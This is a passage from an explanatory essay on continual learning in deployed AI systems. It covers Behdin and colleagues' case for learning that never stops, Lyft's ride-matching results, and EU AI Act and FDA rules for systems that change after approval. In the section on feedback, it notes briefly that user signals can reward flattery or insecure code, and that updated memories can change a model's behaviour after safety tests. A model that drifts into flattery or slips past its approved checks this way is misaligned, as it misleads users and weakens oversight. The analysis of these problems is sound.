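Behdin and colleagues argue that learning should never stop, but only in what they call measurable deployment, where the system cannot reach an optimal policy but a reward signal is still available. They accept that a program that has solved checkers has nothing more to learn, but argue that in most real settings freezing a model wastes information about how to improve it.

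User feedback helps with some of the four sources of change more than others. The case for continued learning is clearest when change has outside causes, such as seasons or worn machinery. Feedback also reveals changes that the system itself causes, but following it can reinforce them. When goals change, for instance because a company adopts a new safety rule, the model will not learn that rule from users' votes unless the developer also changes the reward. And the model can learn from new situations only after it has responded to some of them, possibly badly.

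Lyft's matching system is their best evidence that continual learning pays. Each assignment moves a driver across the city, which affects the matches available next. With the learning system, drivers completed millions more rides a year, adding over $30 million in annual revenue. Before the global launch, Lyft ran switchback experiments, which alternate between two policies in the live service and compare the results. Its team still said that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

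The team credits the system's ability to adapt, but Behdin and colleagues report no comparison with a frozen copy of the same algorithm. Lyft's reward is also easier to trust than a thumbs-up, because a completed ride is close to what both the company and its customers want. Behdin and colleagues' own demonstration uses a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, and this kind of steady drift most favours continual learning.

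Critics could reply that companies already adapt their models by retraining them from time to time. Behdin and colleagues agree that this counts as adaptation, but object that people then decide when and how the system changes, so its adaptation is limited by what those people know. For products like Tab, the disagreement is partly about timing, and the calculation above suggests that replacing the model regularly can be good enough when drift is slow or random.

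Another objection is that developers can test a fixed model exhaustively before release. Behdin and colleagues respond that a fixed model becomes unsafe as the world changes, while a model that keeps learning can adapt to new safety requirements. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy that can take over if the learning model behaves unexpectedly. Their response answers the claim that a fixed model is always safe, but doesn't show that learning from users is safer.

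Biased feedback is the hardest problem for their position. They limit their claim to signals that "can be trusted", yet their examples of reliable feedback include click-through and acceptance rates. Those rates may accurately record what users did and still reward insecure code or flattery. Where such a bias affects safety, the argument for never stopping applies only with some independent source of correction.

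*RADE* (2026) proposes keeping recent facts and user preferences in an external memory that can change quickly, and updating parameters only for stable patterns. Regression tests around each parameter update check that old abilities survive. This makes release tests more manageable, but *Context Scaling* (2026) warns that stored memories can also change a model's behaviour after the checkpoint has passed its safety tests. It recommends versioning both the memories and the checkpoint so that each can be rolled back separately.

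### Rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act addresses continual learning directly, but only for high-risk systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, score people's credit or mark exams, and AI in certain regulated products. The Act does not list code completion as high-risk. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains two main provisions on continual learning.

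Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. It also requires a declared level of accuracy, consistent accuracy throughout a system's life, and, where appropriate, measures against manipulated training data. The consistency requirement could also cover noise and lag. The article sets no numerical limit for any of these requirements.

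If a system undergoes a "substantial modification", Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment to show that it still meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a learning system are exempt if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A provider cannot list future parameters that depend on future users. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), which concerns self-modifying credit systems, suggests describing the set of possible changes and a fixed rule for deciding which to allow. A provider might similarly specify a feedback loop's step size, anchor and release test, but it is unclear whether regulators would accept this when the resulting behaviour is uncertain.

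The 2026 amendments postponed the requirements in Article 15 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They also postponed the provider's duty to undergo the assessment, though not Article 43 itself, so the exemption has little practical effect before those dates.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get future changes approved along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explicitly covers automatic updates, or "continuous learning". A plan describes the intended modifications, the methods and acceptance criteria for testing them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA recommends that a plan include a limited number of specific modifications that the maker can verify. A change outside the plan, or one that doesn't follow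 its methods, will probably need a new submission.

The guidance isn't binding, but the plans have a basis in statute. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the August 2025 version keeps the same three parts and allows updates for all users or for a single site or patient, within the device's intended use. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that makers should record, but not implement, a modification that fails its criteria. It adds that neither the FDA nor the EU explicitly asks for a claim about failure rates.

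One American rule guards against gradual deterioration. Makers bring many medical devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If that earlier device has a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes were made under the plan. The baseline therefore stays fixed until the FDA clears a modified version in a later submission.

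In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI before and after they reach the market. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that the FDA, in its discussion paper, suggests rerunning benchmarks on modified devices and asks how to evaluate an AI system that supervises another. The FDA's guidance on change plans already calls for test data to be kept separate from development, but it sets no accuracy threshold for language models used as judges.
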